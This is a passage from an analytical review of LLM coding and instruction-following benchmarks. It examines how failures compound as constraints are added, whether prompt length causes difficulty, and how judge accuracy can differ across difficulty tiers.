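With five instructions in the prompt, o4 mini still followed 84.1% of them, but Kimi K2's rate fell from 85.0% to 79.1%. Kimi K2's drop is interference, meaning that a model becomes less likely to meet a constraint because other constraints are present. Raising the five-instruction rates to the fifth power gives 42% for o4 mini and 31% for Kimi K2, within a point of their actual scores for following all five. Compounding turned a 5-point difference per instruction into an 11-point gap.

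Interference can be added to the formula. Suppose each extra constraint multiplies a model's per-constraint rate by a factor *q* slightly below 1, so that the rate is *p* when there is one constraint and *pq*^(*k*−1) when there are *k*. The model then meets all of them with probability

$$S(k) = \left(p\,q^{k-1}\right)^k = p^k\,q^{k(k-1)}$$

The exponent of *q* grows with the square of *k*, so even slight interference matters when there are many constraints. Two models might each meet a single constraint 95% of the time, one with no interference and the other with *q* = 0.99. With ten constraints, the first would score 60% and the second 24%.

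### Which instructions, and in what order

One weakness of comparing one instruction with five is that the four extra instructions differ from the first and vary from task to task. Because Zhong and colleagues shuffled the list, the later instructions should be about as hard as the first on average, although only the later ones had to be compatible with those already chosen. If the later instructions were harder for all models, o4 mini's rate should have fallen too.

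Most models in SWE-IF did best on the first instruction when they received all of them in one prompt. With five instructions, Kimi K2 followed the first one 83.4% of the time, almost as often as when it received only one, but followed each of the other four only 77–79% of the time.

As in MultiCodeIF, the type of instruction can matter more than the number. With five instructions in the prompt, Kimi K2 followed 83.9% of those about coding style and o4 mini followed 75.4%. On instructions about program logic, such as the limit on branches, Kimi K2 followed 70.9% and o4 mini 90.3%. If the instructions were independent and these rates held, Kimi K2's rate of following all five would be 17 percentage points higher than o4 mini's on tasks with five style instructions and 42 points lower on tasks with five logic instructions.

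Zhong and colleagues also ran the same tasks as a conversation, in which the model first wrote the code and then received the instructions one at a time. Kimi K2 met all five instructions on 44.0% of tasks and o4 mini on 41.8%, whereas Kimi K2 had trailed by 11 points in the single-prompt test. Someone who gives instructions one at a time but chooses a model by its single-prompt result would therefore pick the lower-scoring of the two.

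### Holding the task fixed

To isolate the effect of the count, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, gave models the same tasks with different numbers of instructions. Their coding benchmark, StyleMBPP, takes 500 basic Python problems and adds one to six of these requirements:

- include the notice of the MIT License, a common open-source software licence
- indent with exactly two spaces
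- describe each function's purpose in a docstring, a short text inside the function
- avoid comparing values with True, False or None using `==` or `!=`
- keep every line to at most 79 characters
- use variable names of at least three characters

The companion writing benchmark, ManyIFEval, has 216 tasks, such as writing a blog post. It adds one to ten instructions to each task from a set of 15, which includes a minimum word count and a ban on commas. In both benchmarks, programs check whether the output follows each instruction.

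Harada and colleagues then tried to predict how often six models would meet all the instructions. They multiplied the success rates of the individual instructions, measured either in prompts with a single instruction or in prompts with as many instructions as the task they were predicting. The table shows how far, on average, the predictions were from the actual success rates.

| Benchmark and number of instructions | Error using single-instruction rates | Error using same-count rates |
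|---|---|---|
| StyleMBPP, 3 | 15 points | 5 points |
| StyleMBPP, 6 | 31 points | 1 point |
| ManyIFEval, 5 | 21 points | 4 points |
| ManyIFEval, 10 | 34 points | 2 points |

Both predictions multiply the rates, so both include compounding. Only the same-count rates include interference, because Harada and colleagues measured them while the model was also handling the other instructions. The difference between the two predictions therefore shows how much interference lowers the scores. Any error that remains with the same-count rates comes from dependence between failures on different instructions and from random error.

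The 1-point error on StyleMBPP is limited evidence because several models almost never met all six instructions, and multiplying success rates always gives a result near zero when one of them is near zero. The ManyIFEval result is stronger evidence because scores on ten instructions varied more. GPT-4o met 94% of instructions given one at a time, which would predict 54% success on lists of ten. When given ten at once, it met 85% of them, which predicts 20%. It met all ten 21% of the time.

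Interference differed enormously between models on StyleMBPP:

| Model | One instruction | All six instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97% | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 1% |

GPT-4o's results are almost what compounding alone would produce. Multiplying its success rates on the six individual instructions gives 68%, the same as its actual score with all six. It scored lowest of the three models with one instruction but led by at least 55 points with six.

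### One clash or general overload?

The line-length limit accounted for most of the drop in the other two models' scores. When it was the only instruction, Gemini 1.5 Pro met it 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97%. When the other five instructions were added, the rates fell to 20% and 2%. Claude met 80% of the six instructions on average, so it must have met the other five about 96% of the time and had not lost track of the whole list.

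The licence notice is a likely cause. In its usual layout, the longest line of the MIT License has 78 characters. Making it a Python comment adds a hash sign and a space, which brings it to 80, one over the limit. A model that copies the licence from memory into comments would break the line limit on every task, however well it programs.

The published scores fit this explanation. Suppose Claude met each instruction 96% of the time regardless of how many others there were, except that it always broke the line limit when the prompt also asked for the licence. If every combination of instructions is equally common, a prompt with *n* of the six contains both of these with probability *n*(*n* − 1)/30. The chance of meeting every instruction is then

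$$\left(1 - \frac{n(n-1)}{30}\right) \times 0.96^n$$

| Instructions | All met, predicted | All met, actual | Share met, predicted | Share met, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 2 | 86% | 84% | 93% | 91% |
| 3 | 71% | 67% | 90% | 88% |
| 4 | 51% | 48% | 86% | 86% |
| 5 | 27% | 29% | 83% | 84% |
| 6 | 0% | 1% | 80% | 80% |

The predictions are never more than 4 points off. Any other pair of instructions that always clashed would produce the same totals, so the fit alone doesn't show that the licence was the cause. But it does suggest that Claude's score collapsed because of a single conflicting pair, and that longer lists lowered the score mainly because they were more likely to contain both instructions.

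Harada and colleagues chose instructions that a program can satisfy together, and this pair is also compatible because a model can wrap the licence text. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) uses the term soft conflict for instructions that are hard to follow together. It measures soft conflicts by giving a model two instructions at a time and checking how often the model follows both. Prompts with more instructions contain more of these conflicts, which explains part of the fall in compliance. The paper suggests that models probably also struggle with the number of instructions itself.

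TeXpert's sample Hard request similarly combines a table with captioned figures inside its cells. A model might handle tables and figures well separately and still fail the request. The all-or-nothing score is the same whether the model's knowledge of LaTeX is faulty or it lacks just one technique.

Soft conflicts also make it risky to extrapolate from short lists of instructions to long ones. Harada and colleagues fitted a curve to StyleMBPP scores for one to three instructions and used it to predict the scores for six. The predictions were off by 14 points on average, and by far more for some models.

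### When failures come together

Failures on different constraints often occur together, although the simple formula assumes they are independent. For example, a model that misunderstands a task may violate most of its constraints.

A model whose failures are concentrated in fewer tasks gets a higher all-or-nothing score for the same per-constraint score. For example, suppose two models each meet 80% of constraints on tasks with five constraints. If one fails each constraint independently, it passes about 33% of tasks. If the other meets every constraint on 80% of tasks and none on the rest, it passes 80%. The 47-point gap comes entirely from how their failures are spread across tasks.

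Gunnu and colleagues tested 14 models on CIFE, whose tasks have about seven constraints each, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The results show some clustering. The third column below is the per-constraint rate raised to the seventh power.

| Model | Constraints met | All met if independent | All met, actual | All met and code correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7% | 79% | 84.0% | 72.0% |
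| GPT-4o | 92.4% | 58% | 65.6% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 53% | 63.8% | 31.0% |

All three models passed more tasks than would be expected if they passed or failed each constraint independently. Part of the difference arises because tasks vary in their number of constraints, and short lists raise the average pass rate more than long lists lower it. Even so, compounding across constraints accounts for most of the gap between o3-mini and GPT-4o, which grows from 4 points on individual constraints to 18 points on whole tasks.

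The clustering of failures matters more on longer lists. In the OctoBench results for coding agents, tasks had about 33 requirements each, and Claude Opus 4.5 met 85.6% of them. It completed 28.1% of tasks, but would have completed fewer than 1% if its failures had been independent. The worked example with models A and B therefore shows how a gap can grow, but shouldn't be used to predict real scores at 30 or 80 constraints.

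Differences in difficulty between constraints have the opposite effect, making the formula overestimate success. If a model meets one constraint every time and another half the time, its average rate is 75%. Squaring that gives 56%, but the model meets both only 50% of the time. These two errors can cancel out, so the formula's close fit to the scores of o4 mini and Kimi K2 does not prove that their failures were independent. On the LiveCodeBench half of the same benchmark, o4 mini met 73.8% of the instructions in tasks with five instructions, so the formula predicts success on 22% of whole tasks. The actual rate was 27.2%.

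### Newer models

The most detailed results on recent models come from writing tasks. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models one to twelve constraints at a time. Many of the 36 constraint types, such as writing sentences of steadily increasing length or avoiding a common letter, are harder than ordinary style rules. Programs checked all the answers. The main scores exclude prompts with deliberately contradictory constraints.

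Averaged over the models, the per-constraint rate was 72% with one constraint. Each further constraint cut it to 92.2% of its previous value, leaving it at 41% with eight. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, but even it met all the constraints less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer.

The rate of decline varied widely. Claude 4.7 Opus kept 97.7% of its per-constraint rate with each added constraint, while DeepSeek V4 Pro kept only 72.1%. These percentages are the values of *q* in the formula above, so the gap between the two models depends heavily on the number of constraints.

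Vasileva concludes that the collapse comes from accumulation, not interference. Much of the apparent disagreement with Harada and colleagues' result is about the definition of interference, which Vasileva uses to mean a clash between particular pairs of constraints. Under the broader definition used here, the fall from 72% to 41% counts as interference, because the same kinds of constraint become harder to meet in longer lists.

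The evidence on pairs of constraints differs. Vasileva found that failures on two constraints were only weakly correlated, averaging 0.067 on a scale where 1 means they always coincide. The strongest correlations were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, one wrong sentence count can break two rules about sentences. StyleMBPP has only six constraints, so one conflicting pair can dominate its results, but it would affect the average much less among 36 types.

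Rankings also depend on the scoring rule. On the all-or-nothing score, Gemini 3.1 Pro came third of the 15 models and beat Llama 3.1 405B by 27 points. On the per-constraint score, it came eleventh and trailed Llama 3.1 405B by 4 points. Vasileva attributes such reversals to differences in how strongly each model's failures cluster.

*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether constraints can stop models from solving coding problems that they would otherwise solve. The models ranged up to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

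### Do constraints break working code?

The scores discussed so far measure whether models follow the added instructions. Evidence conflicts on whether those instructions also make the program itself worse.

On StyleMBPP, the share of programs that passed their tests stayed roughly stable as Harada and colleagues added instructions. In SWE-IF, with five instructions in one prompt, it fell on average by about 6% of its original value (from 50% to 47%, for example). Some models lost more, such as o4 mini, which fell from 52.3% to 47.3% on the BigCodeBench tasks, and Kimi K2, which fell from 63.6% to 53.2% on the LiveCodeBench tasks. Others improved slightly, such as Claude 4 Opus on the BigCodeBench tasks.

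These drops are probably not random variation. When Zhong and colleagues ran four Gemini models five times each, the pass rates usually varied by less than 0.4 points.

The kind of instruction may explain the difference between the two benchmarks. Adding a licence or a docstring doesn't change a program's logic, but a limit of two branches per function can force a model to reorganise the whole solution. Instructions about logic make up 36% of those on the BigCodeBench tasks and 42% on the LiveCodeBench tasks. StyleMBPP's problems are also easier, so a model can be more distracted by the instructions and still solve them.

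Some of the fall in correctness could come from the tests. One instruction tells the model to open files with Python's pathlib library instead of the built-in `open` function. Zhong and colleagues warn that some tests replace `open` with a stand-in, so a correct program that uses pathlib fails because it looks for a real file. But correctness fell just as much on the LiveCodeBench tasks, where only 0.1% of the instructions are about libraries.

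Qi and colleagues designed a stricter test. They collected the problems that a model solved without constraints. From each correct answer, they extracted five constraints that the answer already met, covering its method, length, style, keywords and structure. They then added these constraints to the prompt and ran the model again. Because the model had already met every constraint in a correct answer, adding them should not, in principle, have made the problem harder.

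After five apparently harmless constraints were added, many models failed coding problems they had solved before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 92.6% of the problems it had previously solved, GPT-4.1-mini 50.8% and GLM-Z1-32B only 38.2%. Claude and GPT-4.1-mini had both started with 77.1% accuracy. Multiplying that by the share each kept gives about 71% and 39%, a gap of 32 points.

These figures probably overstate the effect of the constraints somewhat, because some of the original successes were lucky and almost any change to the prompt would lose a few of them. Qi and colleagues checked this for mathematics by rewording the problems to be as long as the constrained versions. Six models kept 93–98% of their successes with the longer wording and 87–91% with the constraints. The researchers did not report the same check for code, where the losses were much larger.

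The effect also depends on what the added text asks for. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* combined demands about output format, the role the model should play and the urgency of the request in 27 conditions. GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 75.0% to 87.8% across these conditions, while the rate for each of the two GPT-4.1 models varied by less than 7 percentage points. Some single constraints did not lower the success rate, and some raised it. The effect of a combination did not equal the sum of the effects of its individual constraints.

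### A real skill, but not the same as harder programming

Meeting many constraints at once is useful in itself. The all-or-nothing score is the right one for a company that rejects code for breaking even one rule in its style guide. For that company, a model that drops from 85% to 30% as the list of constraints grows is worse than one that drops to 41%, because compounding failures reduce how much of the model's code it can accept.

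People's preferences support this view. Zhong and colleagues compared their results with ratings from LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. Combining correctness and instruction-following matched the coding ratings better than using either alone. Instruction-following alone predicted the ranking of models better than correctness alone on BigCodeBench, whose tasks resemble everyday programming, but correctness was the better predictor on LiveCodeBench, whose tasks come from programming contests.

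A wider gap between two models on tasks with more constraints is weak evidence that one is better at harder programming. On HumanEval-Mul, a standard coding benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 scored 82.6% and GPT-4o scored 80.5%. On StyleMBPP with six instructions, DeepSeek-V3 scored 1% and GPT-4o scored 68%. StyleMBPP's underlying problems are basic exercises however many instructions are added, so the 67-point gap cannot come from harder algorithms.

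Models can also score similarly on constraints but differ in programming ability. In the CIFE results above, GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B were less than 2 points apart on meeting all the constraints. When the code also had to be correct, GPT-4o led by 17 points. Gunnu and colleagues did not run the tasks without constraints, so it is unclear how much of that lead would exist without them.

A benchmark can separate these skills if its designers publish three results for the same tasks: correctness without the added constraints, correctness with them, and the success rate on each constraint at each list length. TeXpert combines all three in one pass-or-fail score per request. Two models could be 20 points apart on its Hard tier because one is better at LaTeX, because one fails slightly more often on each of a dozen easy instructions, or because one fails on a single pair of instructions that are hard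 to satisfy together.

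## What prompt length does and does not measure

A prompt with twelve constraints is usually longer than one with two, so tiers based on length partly sort tasks by their number of constraints. But a prompt can also get longer without adding requirements. Four kinds of text add length, and they should affect the success rate differently.

| What makes the prompt longer | Example in a LaTeX request | Likely effect on the success rate |
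|---|---|---|
| More requirements | "Also add a table of contents and a bibliography" | Falls, because the model has more chances to fail |
| Helpful detail | A warning that ordinary figures cause errors inside table cells | Rises, because the model has less to work out |
| Examples | The code for a similar table | Usually rises, but an example can mislead |
| Irrelevant text | A paragraph on the history of the journal | Stays the same or falls |

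The effect of extra requirements also appears in IFCodeBench, a set of 530 problems from *Steerable Instruction Following Coding Data Synthesis with Actor-Parametric Schema Co-Evolution* (2026), where scores fall as the number of instructions rises. A benchmark that reports only accuracy by prompt length does not separate the four effects.

### A steep fall on long prompts

*FindStatBench* (Dan, 2026) tested eleven models on 2,329 tasks from combinatorics, the branch of mathematics that studies arrangements such as permutations, graphs and trees. In 1,993 of the tasks, the model had to write a Python program that calculates a whole number from an object. The other 336, called maps, required a program that turns one object into another. Each model wrote one program per task without being able to run it, and a grader tested the programs on 5.52 million hidden objects in total.

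The table shows the share of hidden objects that the programs handled correctly, averaged so that every task counts equally.

| Model | Under 2,000 characters (844 tasks) | 2,000–4,000 (1,461 tasks) | 4,000–8,000 (23 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.9% | 49.9% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 67.6% | 48.7% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.5% | 54.4% | 15.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 60.6% | 42.7% | 9.3% |
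| Qwen3-235B | 59.1% | 41.8% | 9.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.8% | 43.6% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 55.6% | 39.3% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.6% | 29.6% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.1% | 36.2% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% | 28.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.3% | 16.2% | 1.0% |

One further task has a prompt of more than 8,000 characters, and every model scored zero on it.

Every model's score falls by 12 to 24 points from the first column to the second. Each of those columns covers hundreds of tasks, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The last column is much weaker evidence because it covers only 23 tasks. Each is worth 4.3 points, so a couple of tasks can reorder the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads Qwen3-235B by 10 points on the shortest prompts and 8 on the middle group, but trails by 9 points, or two tasks, on the longest.

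### Long prompts or harder objects?

Dan calls prompt length the sharpest difficulty axis in the benchmark. But the long prompts contain different tasks from the short ones, and their tasks may be harder for reasons other than length.

Each prompt defines the type of object, explains how the benchmark writes it in Python, describes the task and gives examples. Almost every prompt has five examples, so length depends mainly on how long the definitions, descriptions and examples are. Map prompts have to cover both the input and the output objects, which probably makes them longer. Maps are also harder for every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 65.8% of the hidden objects right on number tasks and 50.8% on maps.

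Two types of object defeated all the models. No model got more than 5% of the hidden objects right for set partitions (129 tasks) or binary trees (52 tasks). If the 23 long prompts all concerned these objects, the collapse would have little to do with length. Dan does not break down the long prompts by object type, but the published totals allow some partial checks:

- Only 24 prompts exceed 4,000 characters, so at least 157 of the 181 tasks on set partitions and binary trees have shorter ones. Models therefore fail these tasks at ordinary prompt lengths too.
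- GPT-5.4-mini scored 15.3% on the 23 long prompts, but only 3.9% on set partitions and 0.0% on binary trees. Some of the long prompts are therefore probably about other objects, although the two averages weight tasks differently.
- The two types cannot explain the whole fall between the first two columns. Even if all 181 tasks were in the middle group and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored zero on each, leaving them out would raise its score there only from 49.9% to 57%. It scored 68.9% on the shortest prompts.

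The near-zero scores may not reflect mathematical difficulty either. A set of 52 tasks on binary trees would normally include some easy ones, such as calculating a tree's height, yet several models scored 0.0%. The programs may have misread the benchmark's format for trees. Comparing short and long prompts about the same type of object would test the effect of length better than comparing them across the whole benchmark.

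### What the examples did

Dan also tested Qwen3-235B on the same 199 tasks with zero, one, three and five examples in the prompt.

| Examples | Hidden objects correct | Number tasks only | Maps only | Tasks solved perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.1% | 50.4% | 70.8% | 35.2% |
| 1 | 53.7% | 58.6% | 50.7% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 58.7% | 44.7% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 49.1% | 58.2% | 43.5% | 38.7% |

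Giving five examples instead of none lowers the share of hidden objects correct by 14 points but raises the share of tasks solved perfectly by 3.5 points, from 70 tasks to 77. The two scores move in opposite directions because some tasks have far more hidden objects than others. Dan traced the whole drop on maps to three well-known maps, one of which has 61,219 hidden objects.

One of the three maps is the conjugate of a partition. A partition is a way of writing a number as a sum, such as 4 + 2 + 1. Its conjugate counts how many parts are at least 1, at least 2 and so on, which gives 3 + 2 + 1 + 1. Without examples, Qwen3-235B wrote the standard ten-line program and got every hidden object right. With five examples, it wrote a different program that got 0.06% right and failed all five examples in the prompt. Dan suggests that the examples led the model to look for a pattern instead of using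 an algorithm it could already write.

So examples made a few tasks much harder and a slightly larger number easier. A reader who saw only the 14-point fall could easily conclude that examples make most tasks harder.

### Answers that ran out of space

Output limits can also lower scores on hard tasks, because the reasoning that reasoning models do before answering counts towards the limit. With a limit of 1,600 tokens (pieces of text that average about four characters in English), gpt-oss-120b used all its tokens on reasoning in 36% of its responses, and gpt-oss-20b did so in 46%. Those responses contained no visible code.

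Dan raised the limit to 4,000 tokens for the main results, but 24% and 35% of the responses still reached it. In those cases, the grader used any program it could find in the reasoning. Retrying 557 of these tasks with 8,000 tokens raised the number that gpt-oss-120b solved perfectly across the whole benchmark from 1,147 to 1,213. Similarly, GPT-5.4-mini's first run left 671 tasks without a program, and a retry with a higher token limit produced 567 programs, 62 of them perfect.

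If harder tasks need more reasoning, a fixed output limit will cut off more answers in the harder tiers and would widen the gap between a model that reasons at length and one that answers directly. Truncation cannot explain the whole drop on FindStatBench's longest prompts. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 28.9% in the middle group to 4.5% on the long prompts, but it wrote a program for every task, and only three of the programs had syntax errors, which a cut-off program would usually contain.

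### When more text helps

In other experiments, longer prompts raised scores because they contained more detail about the same task. In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) rewrote the descriptions of 284 programming problems at different levels of detail. The problems were all 164 from HumanEval and 120 from ParEval, a harder benchmark of scientific code in C++. Half of the ParEval problems required OpenMP, a tool for running parts of a program in parallel.

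A language model received the correct solution to each problem and wrote a step-by-step description of the solution. A second model shortened this description to between 10 and 200 words. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved the problems.

| Description in the prompt | HumanEval | ParEval, OpenMP |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the function's name and inputs | 28.0% | 48.3% |
| Summary of up to 200 words | 92.1% | 80.0% |
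| Full step-by-step description | 86.0% | 96.7% |
| The benchmark's original description | 86.6% | 66.7% |

On the OpenMP problems, the full description raised the success rate by 30 points over the original. A rule that set tiers by character count would have moved these problems up a tier, even though the longer description made them easier. On HumanEval, the full description did slightly worse than the 200-word summary, by about 10 problems. Zi and colleagues suggest that very wordy prompts may be redundant or overload the model.

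Zi and colleagues checked that Qwen2.5-Coder-14B could solve each problem from its full description at least 80% of the time, and edited or regenerated 25 of the ParEval descriptions that fell short. High scores for that model were therefore part of the design, so the size of the improvement should be interpreted with caution. The full descriptions also changed the skill being tested, because a model that receives every step only has to translate the steps into code, whereas the original prompt also required it to find them.

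The extra detail also helped a much smaller model. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 66.7% of the OpenMP problems with the original prompts and 76.7% with a random 80% of the paragraphs from the full descriptions. The 1.5B version improved from 30.0% to 42.9%, so the gap between the two models only narrowed from 37 points to 34.

*BioCoder* (2023) reported a similar effect with earlier models. More detailed prompts raised the success rate on Python bioinformatics tasks from 26.0% to 38.6%, but made less difference in Java.

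### BigCodeBench's two prompt formats

BigCodeBench allows a larger comparison because it has two prompts for each of its 1,140 tasks. The Complete version contains a structured description with parameter types, usage examples and notes (*Artificial or Just Artful?*, 2025). Zhuo, Vu and colleagues (*BigCodeBench*, 2025) created the Instruct version by automatically shortening these descriptions to requests with only the essential information. Both versions use the same tests.

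The shorter Instruct prompts are harder than the Complete prompts. Klassert (2026) reports in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* that models scored 8.5% lower on average with Instruct in the benchmark's original evaluation. The difference may not be the same in every tier. *Conv-to-Bench* (2026) lists Qwen2.5-Coder-7B at 48.8% with Complete and 40.4% with Instruct on the full benchmark, but at 20.3% with both on the hard subset.

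Klassert tested whether examples could make up for the missing detail. He added the examples from the Complete versions to the Instruct requests, then had four models attempt every task ten times.

| Model | Instruct | Instruct with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 46.9% | 59.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2% | 57.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 43.4% | 54.5% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 36.2% | 46.1% |

All four models improved by 10 to 12 points. The new prompts also used a different template, so the examples may not account for the whole gain. But examples can specify details that a short request omits, such as the exact form of the output, and the tests fail any program that gets those details wrong. The three maps in FindStatBench were different because their descriptions already contained everything the model needed.

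### Padding a prompt without changing the task

Researchers can measure the effect of length itself by adding irrelevant text to a prompt. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) did this with HumanEval and three other sets of problems in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put the function's description at the start of the prompt, the instruction to write the function at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of essays or blank spaces in between.

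Padding the prompt with blank spaces had little effect on GPT-4o. It solved 68.3% of the HumanEval problems without padding, the same share with 7,500 or 15,000 spaces, and 65.2% with 30,000. Gemini 2.0 lost 11 points with 7,500 spaces but only 2 with 30,000, so the loss did not grow steadily with length. The results for Claude are unreliable because the published table gives identical figures for HumanEval and for an arithmetic task, which is probably a copying error.

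Small open models lost much more. Du and colleagues also ran a version that hid the padding from the model, so only the distance between the description and the instruction changed. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 57.3% to 51.8% with 3,750 hidden tokens, 35.3% with 7,500 and 7.3% with 30,000. Length can therefore widen the gap between two models on an unchanged task, at least when the prompt is thousands of tokens long.

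FindStatBench's prompts of 4,000 to 8,000 characters are only about 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, or somewhat more if they contain many brackets and digits. Even the small Llama model lost only 5.5 points at 3,750 tokens, so length alone is unlikely to have taken much newer models from around 50% to almost zero at half that length.

Distracting text may do more harm than blank space. In an older test of code models, *Evaluating Long Range Dependency Handling in Code Generation LLMs* (2024) found that most models' scores dropped slightly as prompts grew, and that scores on the harder tasks fell consistently as the number of distractors increased.

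In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog (2026) tested how wordiness affects newer models. The models had to return five settings, such as a maximum number of retries, from either a 38-word description or a 664-word one with the same facts. Three models, including one with only 4 billion parameters, succeeded in all eight attempts with both versions.

In a harder version of the test, with 28 similarly named settings, the models succeeded every time with the short description and never with the long one. The long description failed because it left out information, not because of its length. It explained each setting in words but didn't give its exact name, which the answer required. When Arman and Molybog added the names and kept the text long, the models succeeded every time.

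This result is a useful warning for anyone who lengthens prompts, but it is weak evidence that length never matters, because the task only required looking up values. Eight successes out of eight are also compatible with a true success rate as low as about 69%, so the test could have missed a moderate drop.

Real prompts often contain material that is useful for some tasks and irrelevant to others. *EnvTrace* (2025) tested models on writing code to control instruments at a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. With the instructions cut from about 5,000 words to about 2,000, the open models did substantially better and came close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on 116 simple tasks. The shorter version also left out some instrument functions, so the models had fewer functions to choose from as well as a shorter prompt.

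### Length as a stand-in for difficulty

Length can predict difficulty without causing it. In *VerilogMonkey*, Niu, Du and colleagues (2025) used the length of a task's specification or reference solution as an indicator of difficulty. They tested six models on about 200 problems from three benchmarks in Verilog, a language for designing digital circuits. On the first attempt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 75% of the problems in the benchmark with the shortest specifications and solutions, 70% in the next, and 48% in the one with the longest.

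This is weak evidence about specification length, because it compares only three benchmarks, which also differ in other ways. Niu and colleagues sorted individual problems, but by solution length rather than prompt length. When the solution was under 64 tokens, models usually solved the problem on the first attempt. When it was over 1,024 tokens, they often failed even with 512 attempts. A long solution gives a model more places to make a mistake, but a short prompt can require a long solution, as with the one-line request for a coloured periodic table.

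Prompt length also does not capture differences between types of problem. In one of the three benchmarks, 40% of the problems involve mathematical reasoning, such as simplifying a logic table. Niu and colleagues say these problems are not especially complex, but the models did significantly worse on them than on the rest.

Prompt length is very unlikely to explain why TeXpert's Hard tier is difficult. TeXpert's requests average 116, 299 and 558 characters across the three tiers, or about 29, 75 and 140 tokens at four characters per token, and current models handle prompts hundreds of times longer. BigCodeBench's Instruct prompts, which are deliberately short, average about 180 tokens, according to *CASTILLO* (2025). A typical Hard request would also fit easily into FindStatBench's shortest group, on which every model did best.

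Prompt length in TeXpert is probably a proxy for the number of requirements. The sample Simple request has 43 characters per requirement, and the sample Hard request has about 37. If other requests are similar, the character count provides almost no information beyond the number of requirements.

### Crossing length with the number of constraints

A researcher could check this by writing four versions of each request, combining few or many constraints with short or long wording. The example in the table uses 40 characters per constraint in the short wording and 160 in the long.

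| | Short wording | Long wording |
|---|---|---|
| 3 constraints | 120 characters | 480 characters |
| 12 constraints | 480 characters | 1,920 characters |

Two of the versions have the same length but different numbers of constraints, so comparing them shows the effect of the constraints directly. All four versions should concern the same document, and the three constraints should be among the twelve. The wording must not add hints or remove information, which was the flaw in Arman and Molybog's first long description. The constraints should stay in the same order, since most models in SWE-IF followed the first instruction best.

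The effect of wording on a model's success rate *S* is the average of the differences in the two rows:

$$\text{effect of wording} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(S_{3,\text{long}} - S_{3,\text{short}}) + (S_{12,\text{long}} - S_{12,\text{short}})\right]$$

Averaging the differences in the two columns gives the effect of the number of constraints in the same way. The possible results have different explanations:

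| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| More constraints lower the score, but long wording does not | Length was standing in for the number of constraints |
| Long wording lowers the score, but more constraints do not | The model has trouble with longer text, even at these lengths |
| Long wording raises the score | The rewording made the request clearer or added information |
| Long wording lowers the score only when there are 12 constraints | The model loses track of constraints spread through a long text, or small losses on each one compound |
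| Neither makes a difference | The tier is hard for another reason, such as the commands it requires |

The first result is the most likely for TeXpert. Qi and colleagues' check on mathematics problems is consistent with this, because models failed fewer of the problems they had previously solved when the wording was made longer than when constraints were added.

The fourth result could come from compounding alone, or from the model losing track of constraints in long text. Suppose long wording lowers a model's chance of meeting each constraint from 98% to 97%. With three independent constraints, its all-or-nothing score falls from 94% to 91%. With twelve, it falls from 78% to 69%. Per-constraint scores could separate the two explanations, because they would fall by one point in both cases under compounding alone, but by more with twelve constraints if the model were losing track of them.

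The same four versions can show why the gap between two models widens. If wording made no difference to models A and B from the compounding example, they would be 8 points apart on both three-constraint versions and 24 points apart on both twelve-constraint versions. If the gap is wider with long wording than with short wording for the same number of constraints, the increase reflects how well the models handle long text rather than how well they know LaTeX.

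## How grading can differ between easy and hard tiers

Comparing tiers, like comparing four versions of a request, works only if the grader is equally accurate on all of them. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers in a simple tier and 40% in a hard one, even a model that never makes a mistake will score lower in the hard tier. Grading accuracy is then a confounder, like the output limits that cut off long answers in FindStatBench.

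### TeXpert's grading protocol

Kale and Nadadur used an LLM judge that failed any output in which it found an error. They do not describe compiling the LaTeX code into a finished document, so the judge apparently had to find missing braces and misaligned tables by reading the code.

The judge received a reference solution for Hard requests but not for Simple or Average ones. The researchers wrote and checked each reference by hand, and provided it to help the judge identify every requirement. A reference can help a judge notice a missing element, but it can also lead the judge to reject a correct answer that takes a different approach. Either effect would lower scores on the Hard tier only.

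The ranking also mixes scores from two judges, because DeepSeek V3 judged GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, while GPT-4o judged the other models. DeepSeek Coder passed 17.5% of the Hard requests and GPT-4o passed 15%, a difference of one request. If DeepSeek V3 was a slightly stricter judge than GPT-4o, that alone could explain why GPT-4o ranked lower.

Kale and Nadadur checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand and refined its prompt until they considered the results reliable. They do not report how often the judge agreed with human graders, overall or by tier.

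The mix of errors a grader has to judge also changes with the tier. Formatting and cross-reference errors made up 2–11% of each model's errors on Simple requests and 28–38% on Hard ones. These errors are difficult to judge from code, because alignment and spacing depend on how LaTeX lays out the page.

### False alarms

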